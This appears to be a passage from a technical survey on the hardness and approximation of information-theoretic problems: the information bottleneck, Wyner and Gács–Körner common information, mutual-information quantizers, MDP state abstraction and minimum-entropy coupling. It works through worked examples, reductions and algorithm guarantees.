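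Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm computes PF(r) to within 1/(4|X|²) on every table. This error is smaller than the one excluded for the bottleneck because both factors in the excess are of order 1/|X|. The Lagrangian form, which minimises I(Y;T) − β I(X;T), is NP-hard to approximate to within an error of the same order for every fixed rational β between 0 and 1. For β ≥ 1 it is trivial, because T = X is optimal. The argument with independent copies does not carry over to the funnel, because it bounds I(Y;T) from above and the funnel requires a bound from below.

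### Ratios, typical tables and small alphabets

All these results concern additive errors, so they don't rule out an algorithm with a multiplicative guarantee, such as one that always finds at least 99% of the optimum. For K₄, the reduction has to distinguish 1.5238 from 1.5245, a difference of 0.05%, and the ratio gets even closer to 1 for large graphs. Taking copies doesn't widen the relative gap, because it multiplies both values by the same number. Proving that it is NP-hard to decide whether L_β is zero would rule out every multiplicative guarantee, but this proof doesn't do that, because L_{1/2} is positive for both K₄ and the ring.

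The proof also doesn't show whether the problem is hard on typical tables. Its tables are very regular, with X uniform and just two positive entries in each row, which are equal. The problem does stay hard on tables without zeros, though. If, with some small probability q, we replace Y with a uniformly random value, then I(Y;T) changes by at most 2(h(q) + q log₂ |Y|) for every summary T, where |Y| is the number of values of Y. Choosing q as a small enough power of 1/|X| keeps this change below the gap. The corresponding step for J took much more work.

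Y has one value for every vertex of the enlarged graph, so the proof doesn't cover tables where Y takes only a few values, such as a yes-or-no label. Bruno and Vaccaro leave open which structural conditions make the problem tractable. The proof also depends on the randomness in T₁. Setting p = 1 makes T₁ a function of X, and for K₄ it then does worse than T₀, so deterministic summaries require a separate argument.

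## How hard is it to find the best coarse partition?

Many applications need a summary that is a function of X and takes only a few values. A radio receiver has to store each incoming signal in a few bits before it can decode it, and a program that sorts documents by topic often works better if it first groups words that point to similar topics. The task is to divide the values of X into k groups so that the group label T keeps as much information about Y as possible:

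max I(Y;T), over all functions T = f(X) with at most k values.

Engineers call such a function a quantizer. Randomness helped in the bottleneck problem because it can lower I(X;T), which the bottleneck limits. It doesn't help when the limit is on the number of groups. Kurkoski and Yagi (2011) prove in *Quantization of Binary-Input Discrete Memoryless Channels* that some deterministic summary is always optimal. A randomised summary is a function of X and an independent random number U. The information it keeps is at most the average of what it would keep with U fixed at each possible value, so fixing U at its best value does at least as well.

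For example, in the small table from the introduction, only y₃ and y₄ carry information about X, and we want to divide the values of Y into two groups that keep as much of that information as possible. Grouping y₁ and y₂ with y₃ keeps 0.191 of the available 0.333 bits, while tossing a coin to decide where they go keeps only 0.082 bits.

### The loss is a distance to the group average

Since T is a function of X, grouping loses H(Y | T) − H(Y | X) bits, which equals

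I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) = Σ P(x) · D(row x ‖ average of x's group).

Here "row x" means the distribution P(Y | X = x), the group average weights each row by P(x), and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the relative entropy from the previous section. This is a clustering problem in which each x is a point, each group average is a centre, and each point adds to the loss according to its divergence from its group's centre. The loss is zero exactly when all rows within each group are equal, which is the case that merging equal rows handles.

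The following table has four equally likely rows and I(X;Y) = 0.327 bits.

| | y₁ | y₂ | Chance of y₁ in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 5/20 | 0 |
| x₂ | 2/20 | 3/20 | 2/5 |
| x₃ | 3/20 | 2/20 | 3/5 |
| x₄ | 4/20 | 1/20 | 4/5 |

There are seven ways to divide four rows into two groups:

| Groups | Chance of y₁ in each group | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ / x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0 and 3/5 | 0.062 |
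| x₁, x₂ / x₃, x₄ | 1/5 and 7/10 | 0.136 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ / x₄ | 1/3 and 4/5 | 0.203 |
| x₁, x₃ / x₂, x₄ | 3/10 and 3/5 | 0.260 |
| x₃ / x₁, x₂, x₄ | 3/5 and 2/5 | 0.305 |
| x₁, x₄ / x₂, x₃ | 2/5 and 1/2 | 0.320 |
| x₂ / x₁, x₃, x₄ | 2/5 and 7/15 | 0.324 |

In the best partition, x₂, x₃ and x₄ have divergences of 0.117, 0 and 0.132 from their average, and the loss is a quarter of the sum, 0.062. The obvious rule, grouping rows by the value of Y they make more likely, gives the partition in the second line, which loses more than twice as much. Isolating x₁ is better because x₁ rules out y₁. Bhatt, Nazer and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Distilling Quantizers*, show that the obvious rule can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best two groups when I(X;Y) is small.

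### If Y has two values, sort and cut

The three best partitions in the example all cut the sorted list of rows at a single place. Kurkoski and Yagi prove that when Y is binary, some optimal partition into k groups always consists of intervals of the posterior, the chance of y₁ given x. To see why, compare the cost of assigning a row p to a group with average c and to one with average c′:

D(p ‖ c) − D(p ‖ c′) = Σ p(y) log₂ [c′(y)/c(y)].

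The difference between a row p's distances to c and c′ is linear in p, so a flat boundary separates the rows closer to c from those closer to c′. For binary Y, the boundary is a single number. Moving a row to the group with the closer average never raises the loss, and neither does recomputing the averages afterwards.

Dynamic programming then finds the best cuts. Let L(j,i) be the least loss when the first i rows form j groups. The last group starts just after some row h, so

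L(j,i) = min over h < i of [L(j−1,h) + loss from grouping rows h+1 to i].

With 100 rows and ten groups, there are about 1.7 × 10¹² interval partitions, but the recursion needs only about 50,000 comparisons. Kurkoski and Yagi bound the running time by the cube of the number of rows. *A Recursive Quantizer Design Algorithm for Binary-Input Discrete Memoryless Channels* (Dabirnia, Martinez and Guillén i Fàbregas) gives a linear-time algorithm for the reverse problem, finding the fewest groups that keep a given fraction of the information.

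If Y has d values, each row is a point in a space of d − 1 dimensions, and flat boundaries still separate the groups of some optimal partition. With r rows and two groups, trying every cut takes on the order of r^d steps, which is polynomial for fixed d. With k groups, each pair needs its own cut, so the exponent also grows with k. Nguyen and Nguyen (2019), in *Minimizing Impurity Partition Under Constraints*, prove that flat boundaries also suffice for the deterministic information bottleneck, which penalizes H(T) instead of limiting the number of groups. One can still run the dynamic program when d > 2 by ordering the rows and allowing only groups that are intervals in that order. *Dynamic Programming for Sequential Deterministic Quantization of Discrete Memoryless Channels* (2019) gives a condition under which the result is optimal.

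### If Y has many values, the problem is hard

Mumey and Gedeon (2003) prove in *Optimal Mutual Information Quantization is NP-complete* that deciding whether k groups can keep at least θ bits is NP-complete for k ≥ 2, and also when both X and Y have to be grouped. Their proof reduces from the partition problem, as in the section on noise, but with k groups instead of two. The reduction applies here because I(Y;T) = H(T) in a diagonal table.

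The problem is hard even without the many-digit probabilities that proof needs. Cicalese and Laber (2018), in *Approximation Algorithms for Clustering via Weighted Impurity Measures*, show that minimising H(Y | T) is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays hard when all the numbers in the input are small. In a second paper, *Information theoretical clustering is hard to approximate* (2018), they prove that for some fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds a partition whose H(Y | T) is within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum, unless P = NP. This holds even if all values of X are equally likely.

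As in the bottleneck proof, X is an edge of a graph and Y is one of its two ends. The good groups in that proof were cliques. This proof uses triangle-free graphs, where the good groups are stars, which are sets of edges that share a vertex. Grouping p edges into a star loses ½ log₂ p bits per edge, compared with log₂ p for p edges that share no ends. If no vertex has more than three edges, no other group of p edges loses less than a star. When some k vertices touch every edge, the edges divide into k stars and the loss is small. Finding the fewest vertices that touch every edge is the vertex cover problem, which is hard to approximate on these graphs.

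The result also rules out a constant additive error. Each row of these tables has exactly 1 bit of entropy, so H(Y | T) is at least 1 bit. An algorithm that always came within ε bits of the optimum would therefore also come within a factor 1 + ε. It is not yet known whether achieving a constant additive error is hard for J, G and the bottleneck. The proof requires k and the number of values of Y to grow with the table. I(Y;T) then grows too, roughly as the logarithm of the number of vertices, so the excluded error is a shrinking fraction of the information kept.

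### What approximation algorithms guarantee

Chaudhuri and McGregor gave the first algorithm with a guarantee for arbitrary rows in *Finding Metric Structure in Information Theoretic Clustering*. For n equally likely rows, its loss is at most on the order of log n times the minimum. Standard clustering algorithms rely on the triangle inequality, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence violates badly. The divergence can even be infinite, when the second distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under the first.

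Their algorithm replaces every probability with its square root, then runs a k-means algorithm, which minimises squared Euclidean distances to the group centres. The squared distance between two transformed rows is called the Hellinger divergence. For a group of t rows, the Kullback–Leibler loss in nats is at least half the Hellinger loss and at most about 2.8⌈log₂ t⌉ times it. So a partition that is good by one measure is good by the other, up to a logarithmic factor. This comparison can't be improved much, because if t rows each put all their probability on a different value of Y, the Kullback–Leibler loss is ln t per row, while the Hellinger loss stays below 2 per row.

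The difficulty depends heavily on which centres are allowed. If each group's centre has to be one of the original rows instead of an average, Chaudhuri and McGregor prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the best, unless P = NP. A row that gives a tiny probability to something common in its group produces a very large divergence when used as the centre, and avoiding such rows amounts to solving a hard covering problem. When the centres are unrestricted and the goal is to minimise the largest divergence instead of the total, they rule out every factor below 3.320.

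They also show that for rows close to uniform, the divergence is almost proportional to squared Euclidean distance. Shifting and shrinking the points of any k-means instance moves them close to the uniform distribution, so an algorithm that approximates the loss would approximate k-means almost as well. But k-means is hard to approximate to better than some constant factor. Approximating the loss is therefore hard even on tables whose entries are all nearly equal, a case that Bruno and Vaccaro leave open for J and G.

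Cicalese and Laber approximate H(Y | T) instead of the loss. Their algorithm finds a partition whose H(Y | T) is within a factor on the order of log² min{k,d} of the minimum, regardless of the number of rows. It relies on a theorem that some partition this good has at most one group containing rows with different most likely values of Y. Dynamic programming can search partitions of that form. In *New results on information theoretic clustering*, Cicalese, Laber and Murtinho (2019) report that a method built on these ideas did well in experiments, particularly with many groups.

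An approximation guarantee for H(Y | T) is weaker than one for the loss, because H(Y | T) includes the uncertainty H(Y | X), which no grouping can remove. In the example, H(Y | X) = 0.666 bits. For the partition in the second line, H(Y | T) is only 10% above its minimum, but the loss is 2.2 times its minimum. An algorithm can therefore have a good approximation factor for H(Y | T) and still lose most of the information that k groups could have kept.

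### How much information k groups can keep

We can bound how much information the best partition keeps without finding that partition. Bhatt and colleagues show that with r rows, the best k groups keep at least a fraction (k − 1)/r of I(X;Y), and at most log₂ k bits. One partition that meets the lower bound gives each of the k − 1 rows with the largest P(x) · D(row x ‖ P(Y)) its own group and puts the rest together. In the example, this partition isolates x₁ and is optimal.

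A bound on the additive loss depends on d instead of r. The best k groups lose at most on the order of k^(−2/(d−1)) bits, and for some tables they do lose that much. The number of rows doesn't matter because each x affects the loss only through its probability and the conditional distribution of Y given x, which is a point in a space of d − 1 dimensions. Dividing that space into k cells gives cells of width about k^(−1/(d−1)), and the loss grows roughly as the square of the width. Doubling the number of groups cuts the bound to a quarter when Y is binary, but halving the bound takes 32 times as many groups when Y has eleven values.

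An additive bound is not very informative when I(X;Y) is tiny. For binary Y with I(X;Y) = β, Bhatt and colleagues prove that keeping a fixed fraction of the information takes at most on the order of log(1/β) groups, and that some tables need that many. At β = 2⁻³⁰, two groups keep at most about a tenth of the information for some tables. Their theorem guarantees keeping half only with 3,121 groups, though the constants are probably far from tight.

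Each extra group can also add more information than the one before. Suppose Y has four equally likely values and X names one of the three values Y does not have, chosen at random. Two groups keep 0.123 bits, and four groups keep all 0.415.

### Nearly equal states

We can also fix a tolerance, rather than the number of groups, and ask for the fewest groups that respect it. With zero tolerance, this is the easy problem of merging equal rows. Any positive tolerance changes the problem, because near-equality is not transitive. In the example, suppose two rows may share a group if their chances of y₁ differ by at most 1/5. Then x₃ may join x₂ or x₄, but x₂ and x₄ may not be together. Both choices give three groups, with losses of 0.015 and 0.017 bits. When the rows lie on a line, sweeping from one end finds the fewest groups. In higher dimensions there is no such order, and how we group some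 rows can affect how we can group others.

Even-Dar and Mansour showed, for example, that it is NP-complete to decide whether a Markov decision process has an ε-homogeneous partition with at most K blocks. A partition of the states is ε-homogeneous if, for every action, each state's reward and probabilities of moving to each block are within ε of values common to its block. The idea comes from *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*. The proof reduces from the problem of covering points with K sets of diameter at most ε. Each point becomes a state, its coordinates become the rewards for different actions, and every action leads to a uniformly random state. Because the transitions are all identical, the difficulty comes entirely from grouping states with similar rewards.

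The approximation algorithm joins states that might share a block and finds the connected components, much like the search for the common part. It first puts an edge between any two states whose rewards differ by at most ε. It then repeatedly deletes edges between states whose probabilities of moving into each component differ by more than ε, summed over the components. Two states that share a block in some ε-homogeneous partition always stay joined, so there are never more components than the smallest such partition has blocks.

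A component may still contain a long chain of states, each close to the next, whose ends are far apart. If every shortest path in a process with n states has fewer than √n steps, the algorithm merges each component into one block, which multiplies the tolerance by at most √n. Otherwise, it leaves the process unchanged, and even the smallest partition has at least about √n/2 blocks, because a shortest path can contain at most two states from any one block. With 10,000 states, the result has either up to 100 times the intended error or up to 200 times as many states as necessary.

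How the tolerance is measured also affects how well an agent does if it plans in the smaller process. Even-Dar and Mansour show that if ε limits the total difference in transition probabilities, the resulting policy loses at most 2εV/(1 − γ) in value, where γ is the discount factor and V is the largest possible discounted reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 200ε. If ε limits only the difference for each block, many small differences can add up, and the policy can be arbitrarily bad however small ε is.

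Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, obtain similar bounds for other criteria for merging states. One criterion merges states whose optimal Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. A Q-value is the expected discounted reward from taking an action and then behaving optimally. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², which is again 200ε at γ = 0.9. No policy can earn more than 10 in total, so the bound is informative only for ε below 0.05. Their bound for merging states with similar rewards and transitions also grows with the number of states. With 100 states it is about 180,000ε, which is informative only for ε below about 0.00006. *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* bounds differences in value more tightly than earlier bisimulation metrics, using a measure of similarity that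 can match different actions in different states.

None of these guarantees requires the smallest partition. For example, once the optimal Q-values are known, we can round each one down to a multiple of ε and merge states whose rounded values all agree. Agreement after rounding is transitive, so it determines the partition uniquely, and the bound of 2ε/(1 − γ)² applies. Rounding may separate states whose values are very close but lie on opposite sides of a boundary. With m actions, it splits each group of the smallest partition into at most 2^m pieces. But computing the optimal Q-values already solves the original process, so this abstraction does not make planning easier.

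## Which algorithms and special cases keep a guarantee?

The hardness proofs rule out fast algorithms only when the allowed error is very small, so one that comes within a hundredth of a bit on every table could still exist. Bruno and Vaccaro say that designing approximation algorithms with provable guarantees is perhaps the most important open problem about the bottleneck.

Some weak guarantees follow directly from the definitions. Both J and G lie between I(X;Y) and min(H(X), H(Y)), so the midpoint of that interval is within

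½ · min{H(X|Y), H(Y|X)}

bits of each. This is accurate when one variable nearly determines the other. For the bottleneck, let T reveal X with probability R/H(X) and be blank otherwise. This summary uses exactly R bits about X and keeps a fraction R/H(X) of I(X;Y). For the small table from the introduction it is optimal, but in general it may keep far less than the best summary. Better guarantees need either a special kind of distribution or a small number of values.

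### Distributions with a formula

If X and Y are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, then

J = ½ log₂ [(1 + |ρ|)/(1 − |ρ|)] and I(X;Y) = ½ log₂ [1/(1 − ρ²)].

At ρ = 1/2, J is 0.79 bits and I(X;Y) is 0.21 bits. The difference is always log₂(1 + |ρ|), which is less than 1 bit. For positive ρ, an optimal mediator is a standard Gaussian W, with

X = √ρ · W + √(1−ρ) · N₁ and Y = √ρ · W + √(1−ρ) · N₂,

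where N₁ and N₂ are independent noise. The difficult part is to show that no other kind of W does better. Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, give a new proof of this. They replace the independence constraint with a penalty and show that Gaussian variables minimise the resulting combination of entropies.

Gaussian vectors reduce to the same formula. A suitable change of coordinates for each vector turns the two vectors into independent pairs of numbers. The correlations within these pairs are the canonical correlations, which are the singular values of K_X^(−1/2) K_XY K_Y^(−1/2), where K_X and K_Y are the covariance matrices of the two vectors and K_XY contains the covariances between them. J is the sum of the formula over the pairs, so canonical correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 give 2.12 + 0.79 ≈ 2.92 bits. Standard linear algebra computes J quickly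 from the covariances. The same W doesn't give G, because a continuous variable has infinite entropy.

Wyner himself solved the case of two fair bits that differ with probability a ≤ 1/2:

J = 1 + h(a) − 2h((1 − √(1−2a))/2).

W is then a third fair bit, and X and Y are copies of it with independent noise. At a = 0.1, each copy differs from W with probability 0.053, J is 0.873 bits, and I(X;Y) is 0.531 bits.

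The bottleneck also has a formula for these two fair bits. Given a limit R, find the q ≤ 1/2 with h(q) = 1 − R. Then

IB(R) = 1 − h(a(1−q) + (1−a)q).

At a = 0.1, a summary with half a bit about X keeps 0.303 of the 0.531 bits about Y. Bruno and Vaccaro list extensions to other symmetric channels with uniform inputs. For scalar Gaussian variables, the best summary is X plus Gaussian noise. With ρ = 1/2, a summary with one bit about X keeps 0.150 of the 0.208 bits about Y. For Gaussian vectors, the best summary consists of noisy projections of X onto the canonical-correlation directions.

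In another special case, X determines Y, as when every image in a collection has one correct label. Then IB(R) = min{R, H(Y)}. No summary can do better, because I(Y;T) never exceeds I(X;T) or H(Y), and a T that equals the label with some probability and is otherwise blank attains the bound. But maximizing I(Y;T) − βI(X;T) does not trace out this curve. For every β between 0 and 1, the maximum is (1 − β)H(Y) and every optimal summary keeps exactly H(Y) bits about X, so varying β within this range finds only one point on the curve. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, who described this problem in 2019, proposed penalizing the square of I(X;T) instead. The optimum is then at I(X;T) = 1/(2β) whenever that is at most H(Y), so different values of β in that range give different points.

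### When one variable takes few values

The hardness proofs for J and the bottleneck rely on tables in which both X and Y have many values. If either variable has a fixed number of values, a fine grid and a convex program approximate both quantities to within any ε, in time polynomial in the size of the table and in 1/ε.

Take J first, and suppose X has few values. Each value w of a mediator comes with a distribution Q_w over the values of X. Restrict these distributions to a grid, with one w for each grid point. The remaining unknowns are the probabilities P(w,y), which must satisfy the linear equations

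Σ_w Q_w(x) P(w,y) = P(x,y).

Because X and Y are independent given W, the objective is H(X,Y) − H(X|W) − H(Y|W). When the Q_w are fixed, H(X|W) is linear in the unknowns and H(Y|W) is concave, so the problem is convex and every local optimum is global.

Restricting Q to the grid loses little accuracy. Any Q is an average of nearby grid points, so we can split its piece of the table among those points without changing the total, and the entropies barely change. The result is always a valid mediator, so its value is an upper bound on J. For the small table, a grid of three points, which give x₁ probability 0, 1/2 or 1, contains an optimal mediator and yields J ≈ 0.918.

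For the bottleneck with few values of Y, we use the clustering view from the previous section. Each t has a centre c_t, a distribution over the values of Y, and the problem is to minimise

Σ P(x) P(t|x) · D(row x ‖ c_t) + β I(X;T)

over both the encoder and the centres. For fixed centres this is convex in the encoder. So we can again list a grid of centres, excluding those with extremely small probabilities, and let the convex program decide which to use. A limit on I(X;T) works just as well as a price. The hardness proof for the bottleneck excluded errors that shrink polynomially with the table, and this algorithm achieves such errors when the number of labels is fixed. No proof of that kind can therefore extend to yes-or-no labels unless P = NP.

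If X has few values instead, the grid contains candidate conditional distributions of X given a value of T. Both I(X;T) and I(Y;T) are linear in the weights on these distributions, so a linear program is enough to choose the weights. Asoodeh and Calmon proved that some optimal T has at most |X| values, so the final summary can be small even if the grid is large.

Computation time rises steeply with the number of values the smaller variable can take. If probabilities are restricted to multiples of 0.01, there are 101 distributions on two values and about 4.3 trillion on ten.

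G needs a different method, because splitting a piece among grid points raises H(W). Some optimal W has at most as many values as the table has entries, because for given shapes of the pieces, H(W) is concave in their masses and so is smallest at a corner of the allowed set, where few masses are positive. If both alphabets are fixed, we can therefore divide the possible masses into small boxes and check, for each box, whether a mediator with masses in that box exists. Each check amounts to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with a fixed number of unknowns has a solution, which known algorithms can do in polynomial time. The method is far too slow for practical use, but it shows that G is not hard to approximate on small tables, even when the probabilities are complicated.

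Coban, Shkel and Telatar (2026), in *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations*, found a similar pattern in a related problem. They ask whether there is a Z, independent of X, that carries the full H(Y|X) bits about Y and, together with X, determines Y. Deciding this is NP-complete, but their exact algorithm takes time exponential only in |X| and polynomial in |Y|.

### Improving a solution step by step

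In practice, most people use local methods, which run on tables of any shape. For the bottleneck, the original algorithm of Tishby, Pereira and Bialek starts from a random encoder and repeats three updates:

P(t) = Σ_x P(x) P(t|x)

P(y|t) = Σ_x P(x) P(t|x) P(y|x) / P(t)

P(t|x) ∝ P(t) · 2^(−D(row x ‖ P(Y|t))/β)

The first two updates recompute the size and centre of each cluster. The third shifts the assignment of each x towards clusters with nearby centres, more sharply when β is low. No round lowers the objective I(Y;T) − β I(X;T), and the algorithm converges to a stationary point, where further updates change nothing.

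A stationary point can be far from the optimum. If T is independent of X, every centre equals P(Y), all the divergences for a given x are equal, and the updates return the same useless summary with an objective of zero. A subtler example is the summary T₀ in the hardness proof, which gives the added triangle containing the edge X. Each edge lies in only one added triangle, so its divergence from every other centre is infinite, and the updates leave T₀ unchanged. T₀ is optimal for the ring of six vertices but not for K₄. The algorithm stops at T₀ for both graphs, and to know whether T₀ is optimal we would have to know whether the graph has a 4-clique.

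*A Provably Convergent Information Bottleneck Solution via ADMM* (2021) uses the alternating direction method of multipliers, which treats linked quantities, such as P(t|x) and P(t), as separate variables, optimises them in turn and penalises any mismatch. The paper proves that this converges for every value of the trade-off parameter, but again only to a stationary point.

For J, Huang and El Gamal (2024), in *Efficient Solvers for Wyner Common Information with Application to Multi-Modal Clustering*, replace the independence constraint with a penalty on I(X;Y|W). The identity

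I(X;Y|W) = I(X,Y;W) − I(X;W) − I(Y;W) + I(X;Y)

turns the problem into minimising I(X,Y;W) − κ[I(X;W) + I(Y;W)], where κ approaches 1 as the penalty grows. Both parts are convex functions of P(w|x,y), so the objective is a difference of convex functions. At each step, the solver replaces the subtracted part with its tangent at the current solution and minimises the convex function that results. This gives a closed formula:

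new P(w|x,y) ∝ P(w) · [P(x|w)/P(x) · P(y|w)/P(y)]^κ.

At κ = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule for a model in which X and Y are independent given W. A second solver makes the opposite compromise by keeping X and Y exactly independent given W but letting their joint distribution differ slightly from the table. When X and Y have 16 values each and W has eight, this solver adjusts 256 numbers, while the first adjusts 2,048.

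Huang and El Gamal tested both solvers on tables generated from a hidden variable with eight equally likely values. They used 20 penalty settings, with 25 random starts for each and up to 10,000 iterations per run. In the first test, each observed value reveals the hidden one. Both solvers found the optimum of 3 bits. An existing gradient-based solver missed it and took up to a hundred times as long. However, the hidden value is the common part of this table, so the linear-time component search also finds the optimum, without random starts.

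The second test is harder, because each observation points to a neighbouring hidden value with probability 0.1. The difference-of-convex solver reached about 2.6 bits, and the other solver did worse. The 2.6 bits improves on using the hidden variable as the mediator, which gives I(X,Y;W) ≈ 2.92 bits. But the general lower bound, I(X;Y), is only 2.14 bits, so the experiment doesn't show how close 2.6 is to J.

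The penalty adds another uncertainty because even a small leftover dependence can make the result too low. In Sula and Gastpar's formula for Gaussian variables with ρ = 1/2, allowing I(X;Y|W) to be 0.01 bits instead of zero lowers the minimum of I(X,Y;W) from 0.79 to 0.62 bits. A solver's output is an upper bound on J only if W is exactly a mediator. If it is, the gap between the output and I(X;Y) bounds the error, which gives a guarantee for that one table after the solver has run.

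### Structure in the table

If the table can be split into r nonnegative rank-one pieces, then J and G are at most log₂ r. Arora, Ge, Kannan and Moitra, in *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization – Provably* (2012), gave an algorithm that finds such a split, if one exists, in polynomial time for fixed r. The exponent in its running time grows with r, and they showed that some growth is unavoidable unless the satisfiability problem 3-SAT has a subexponential algorithm.

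They avoid this growth for separable tables, in which every piece has an anchor, a column that belongs to it alone. For example, if the pieces are topics and the columns are words, a word that occurs only in texts about football, such as "goalkeeper", is an anchor for that topic. Dividing each column by its total gives a point P(X|y), which is a mixture of the points P(X|w) for the r pieces. An anchor's point is the same as its piece's point. The anchors are therefore the columns whose points are not mixtures of the others, and linear programs can find them quickly for any r.

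In the small table, y₁ and y₂ are mixtures of y₃ and y₄, so the anchors are y₃ and y₄. The mediator is then W = X, which is not optimal for J. An algorithm that efficiently finds the fewest pieces therefore guarantees only the upper bound log₂ r on J.

For continuous variables there is a guarantee of a different kind. A density is log-concave if its logarithm is a concave function, as it is for Gaussian variables and for uniform distributions on convex regions. Li and El Gamal proved in *Distributed Simulation of Continuous Random Variables* (2017) that for two variables with a log-concave joint density,

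I(X;Y) ≤ J ≤ G ≤ I(X;Y) + 24 bits, approximately.

For a uniform distribution on a region, the region is divided into squares of different sizes, and the mediator W is the square containing the point. Inside a square, the two coordinates are independent. Large squares cover most of the region, so W usually takes one of a few likely values. For this class of densities, mutual information therefore estimates J and G to within 24 bits. That is useful only when the variables share much more than 24 bits of information, and in the Gaussian example J itself is below 1 bit.

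Finite tables have no such bound. A projective plane is a system of points and lines in which any two lines meet in exactly one point. One such plane has 993 points and 993 lines, with 32 points on each line and 32 lines through each point. Let X be a random line and Y a random point on it. Two rows of this table share only one positive column, so no rectangle of positive entries has more than 32 cells. By the rectangle bound from the NP-hardness proof for J,

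J = G = log₂ 993 ≈ 9.96 bits, but I(X;Y) = log₂(993/32) ≈ 4.96 bits.

Larger planes make the difference of 5 bits as large as we like.

### What trained networks bound

When X is an image or a recording, the table is too large for any of the methods above, and researchers train neural networks on samples instead. The variational bottleneck, which Alemi, Fischer, Dillon and Murphy introduced in 2016, uses one network as the encoder P(t|x) and another as a decoder q(y|t) that predicts Y from T. It also compares the distribution of T with a simple reference distribution r(t), such as a Gaussian. For any choice of these three,

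L_β ≥ H(Y) + E[log₂ q(Y|T)] − β E[D(P(T|X) ‖ r)],

where L_β is the largest possible value of I(Y;T) − β I(X;T). The decoder term underestimates I(Y;T) and the reference term overestimates I(X;T), so every point the method reports lies on or below the true bottleneck curve.

For a given encoder, the bound is too low by exactly E[D(P(Y|T) ‖ q)] + β D(P(T) ‖ r). Better decoders and references shrink this gap, but the bound doesn't measure how far the encoder is from optimal, which may be a long way. L_β is at most (1 − β) I(X;Y), because I(Y;T) exceeds neither I(X;T) nor I(X;Y). For K₄ at β = 1/2 this limit is 1.06 bits, more than four times the 0.24 bits of the best summary we have seen. The lower bound also assumes exact averages. If the averages are taken over the training samples, a decoder can fit noise and make the estimate too high, so they have to come from fresh data.

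Kleinman, Achille, Soatto and Kao (2022) apply similar methods to K in *Gács–Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*. Their networks encode each of two views into a shared part and a private part, and training penalises differences between the two shared parts. If the shared parts agree exactly, their entropy is a lower bound on K. But small differences can remain despite the penalty, and the estimate can then be far above K. In the noisy two-block table from an earlier section, for example, the block labels carry 1 bit although K = 0. A network that finds these labels has probably found what its user wanted, but its output is neither an upper nor a lower bound on K.

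### An NP-hard neighbour with an approximation scheme

Minimum-entropy coupling is strongly NP-hard but can be approximated very well. The task is to find the lowest-entropy joint distribution with a given list of marginals. For two marginals, this maximizes the mutual information between the variables.

For years, the guarantees improved by fractions of a bit, until the best polynomial-time algorithm came within 0.53 bits of the optimum for two distributions and 1.22 bits for any number. *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (Compton, 2025) then gave an algorithm that comes within any chosen ε, in polynomial time when ε and the number of distributions are fixed. The algorithm rounds the probabilities to a limited set of values and matches them from largest to smallest, using a dynamic program that records only how many probabilities of each size remain within a sliding window.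 When a large probability has no partner of similar size, the algorithm can halve it repeatedly until it does.

The running time is n^O(m⁷ · 2^(6m) · log⁴(1/ε)/ε²) for distributions with n values. For two distributions and ε = 0.1, the expression inside the O(·) is above six billion, so the older algorithms remain the practical choice. In *Learning from Totally Unpaired Data via Minimum Conditional Entropy Coupling*, Li, Chen and Asoodeh (2026) study a version that minimises the uncertainty about one variable given all the others. This version is also NP-hard, and their linear-programming method comes within O(log log N) bits of the minimum, where N is the number of entries in the joint table.

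The coupling result doesn't extend to J or G. Rounding helps with couplings because the hard part is making many different probabilities add up exactly. The hard tables for J and G have only one or two distinct positive entries, so there is nothing to round, and the difficulty comes from where the zeros are. Still, the coupling result shows that NP-hardness alone doesn't rule out a constant error.

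| Method | Input | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed formulas | Gaussian covariances; some symmetric, erasure or deterministic tables | Exact J or IB(R) | A formula or standard linear algebra |
| Grid and convex program | Table with \|X\| or \|Y\| fixed | J and IB(R) within ε | Polynomial in table size and 1/ε; exponent grows with the smaller alphabet |
| Boxes of masses | Table with \|X\| and \|Y\| fixed | G within ε | Polynomial, but impractical |
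| Iterative updates, ADMM, Huang and El Gamal's solvers | Any table | Stationary point only | Cheap steps, many random starts |
| Anchor columns | Separable table | Fewest pieces r, so J ≤ G ≤ log₂ r | Polynomial |
| Mutual information as an estimate | Log-concave density of two variables | J and G within about 24 bits | Cost of computing I(X;Y) |
| Variational bottleneck | Samples | Lower bound on L_β, up to sampling error | Training a network |
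| Gács–Körner autoencoder | Samples | Lower bound on K only if the shared parts agree exactly | Training a network |
| Compton's coupling algorithm | m distributions, m fixed | Minimum coupling entropy within ε | Polynomial for fixed ε, with a huge exponent |

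## What changes when the distribution is too large to write down?

The algorithms so far start from a full table, which for many systems is too large to write down. Take 1,000 magnetic atoms that each point up or down, and let X be the state of the first 500 and Y the state of the rest. The table has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹ entries, too many for even a linear-time algorithm. But a sampling circuit, which computes a pair (x,y) from a string of fair random bits, may need only a few thousand gates to generate the states.

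Sometimes a short description of the distribution is enough. For Gaussian vectors, for example, we can compute J from the covariances alone. But for distributions described by general circuits, even the quantities that are easy to compute from a table become hard to compute.

### The common part without a table

For the 1,000 atoms, the component search that finds the common part would have to mark up to 2⁵⁰¹ vertices.

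In *Succinct representations of graphs* (1983), Galperin and Wigderson studied graph problems whose input is a short description of a huge graph. They proved that a large class of these problems is NP-hard and found no nontrivial one they could solve in polynomial time. *Complexity of problems on graphs represented as OBDDs* (1999) recounts that Papadimitriou and Yannakakis later showed that succinct input generally makes a problem exponentially harder. According to *A Survey of the Complexity of Succinctly Encoded Problems* (2016), the clique problem with succinct input is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. NEXP is provably larger than P, so the succinct clique problem has no polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP.

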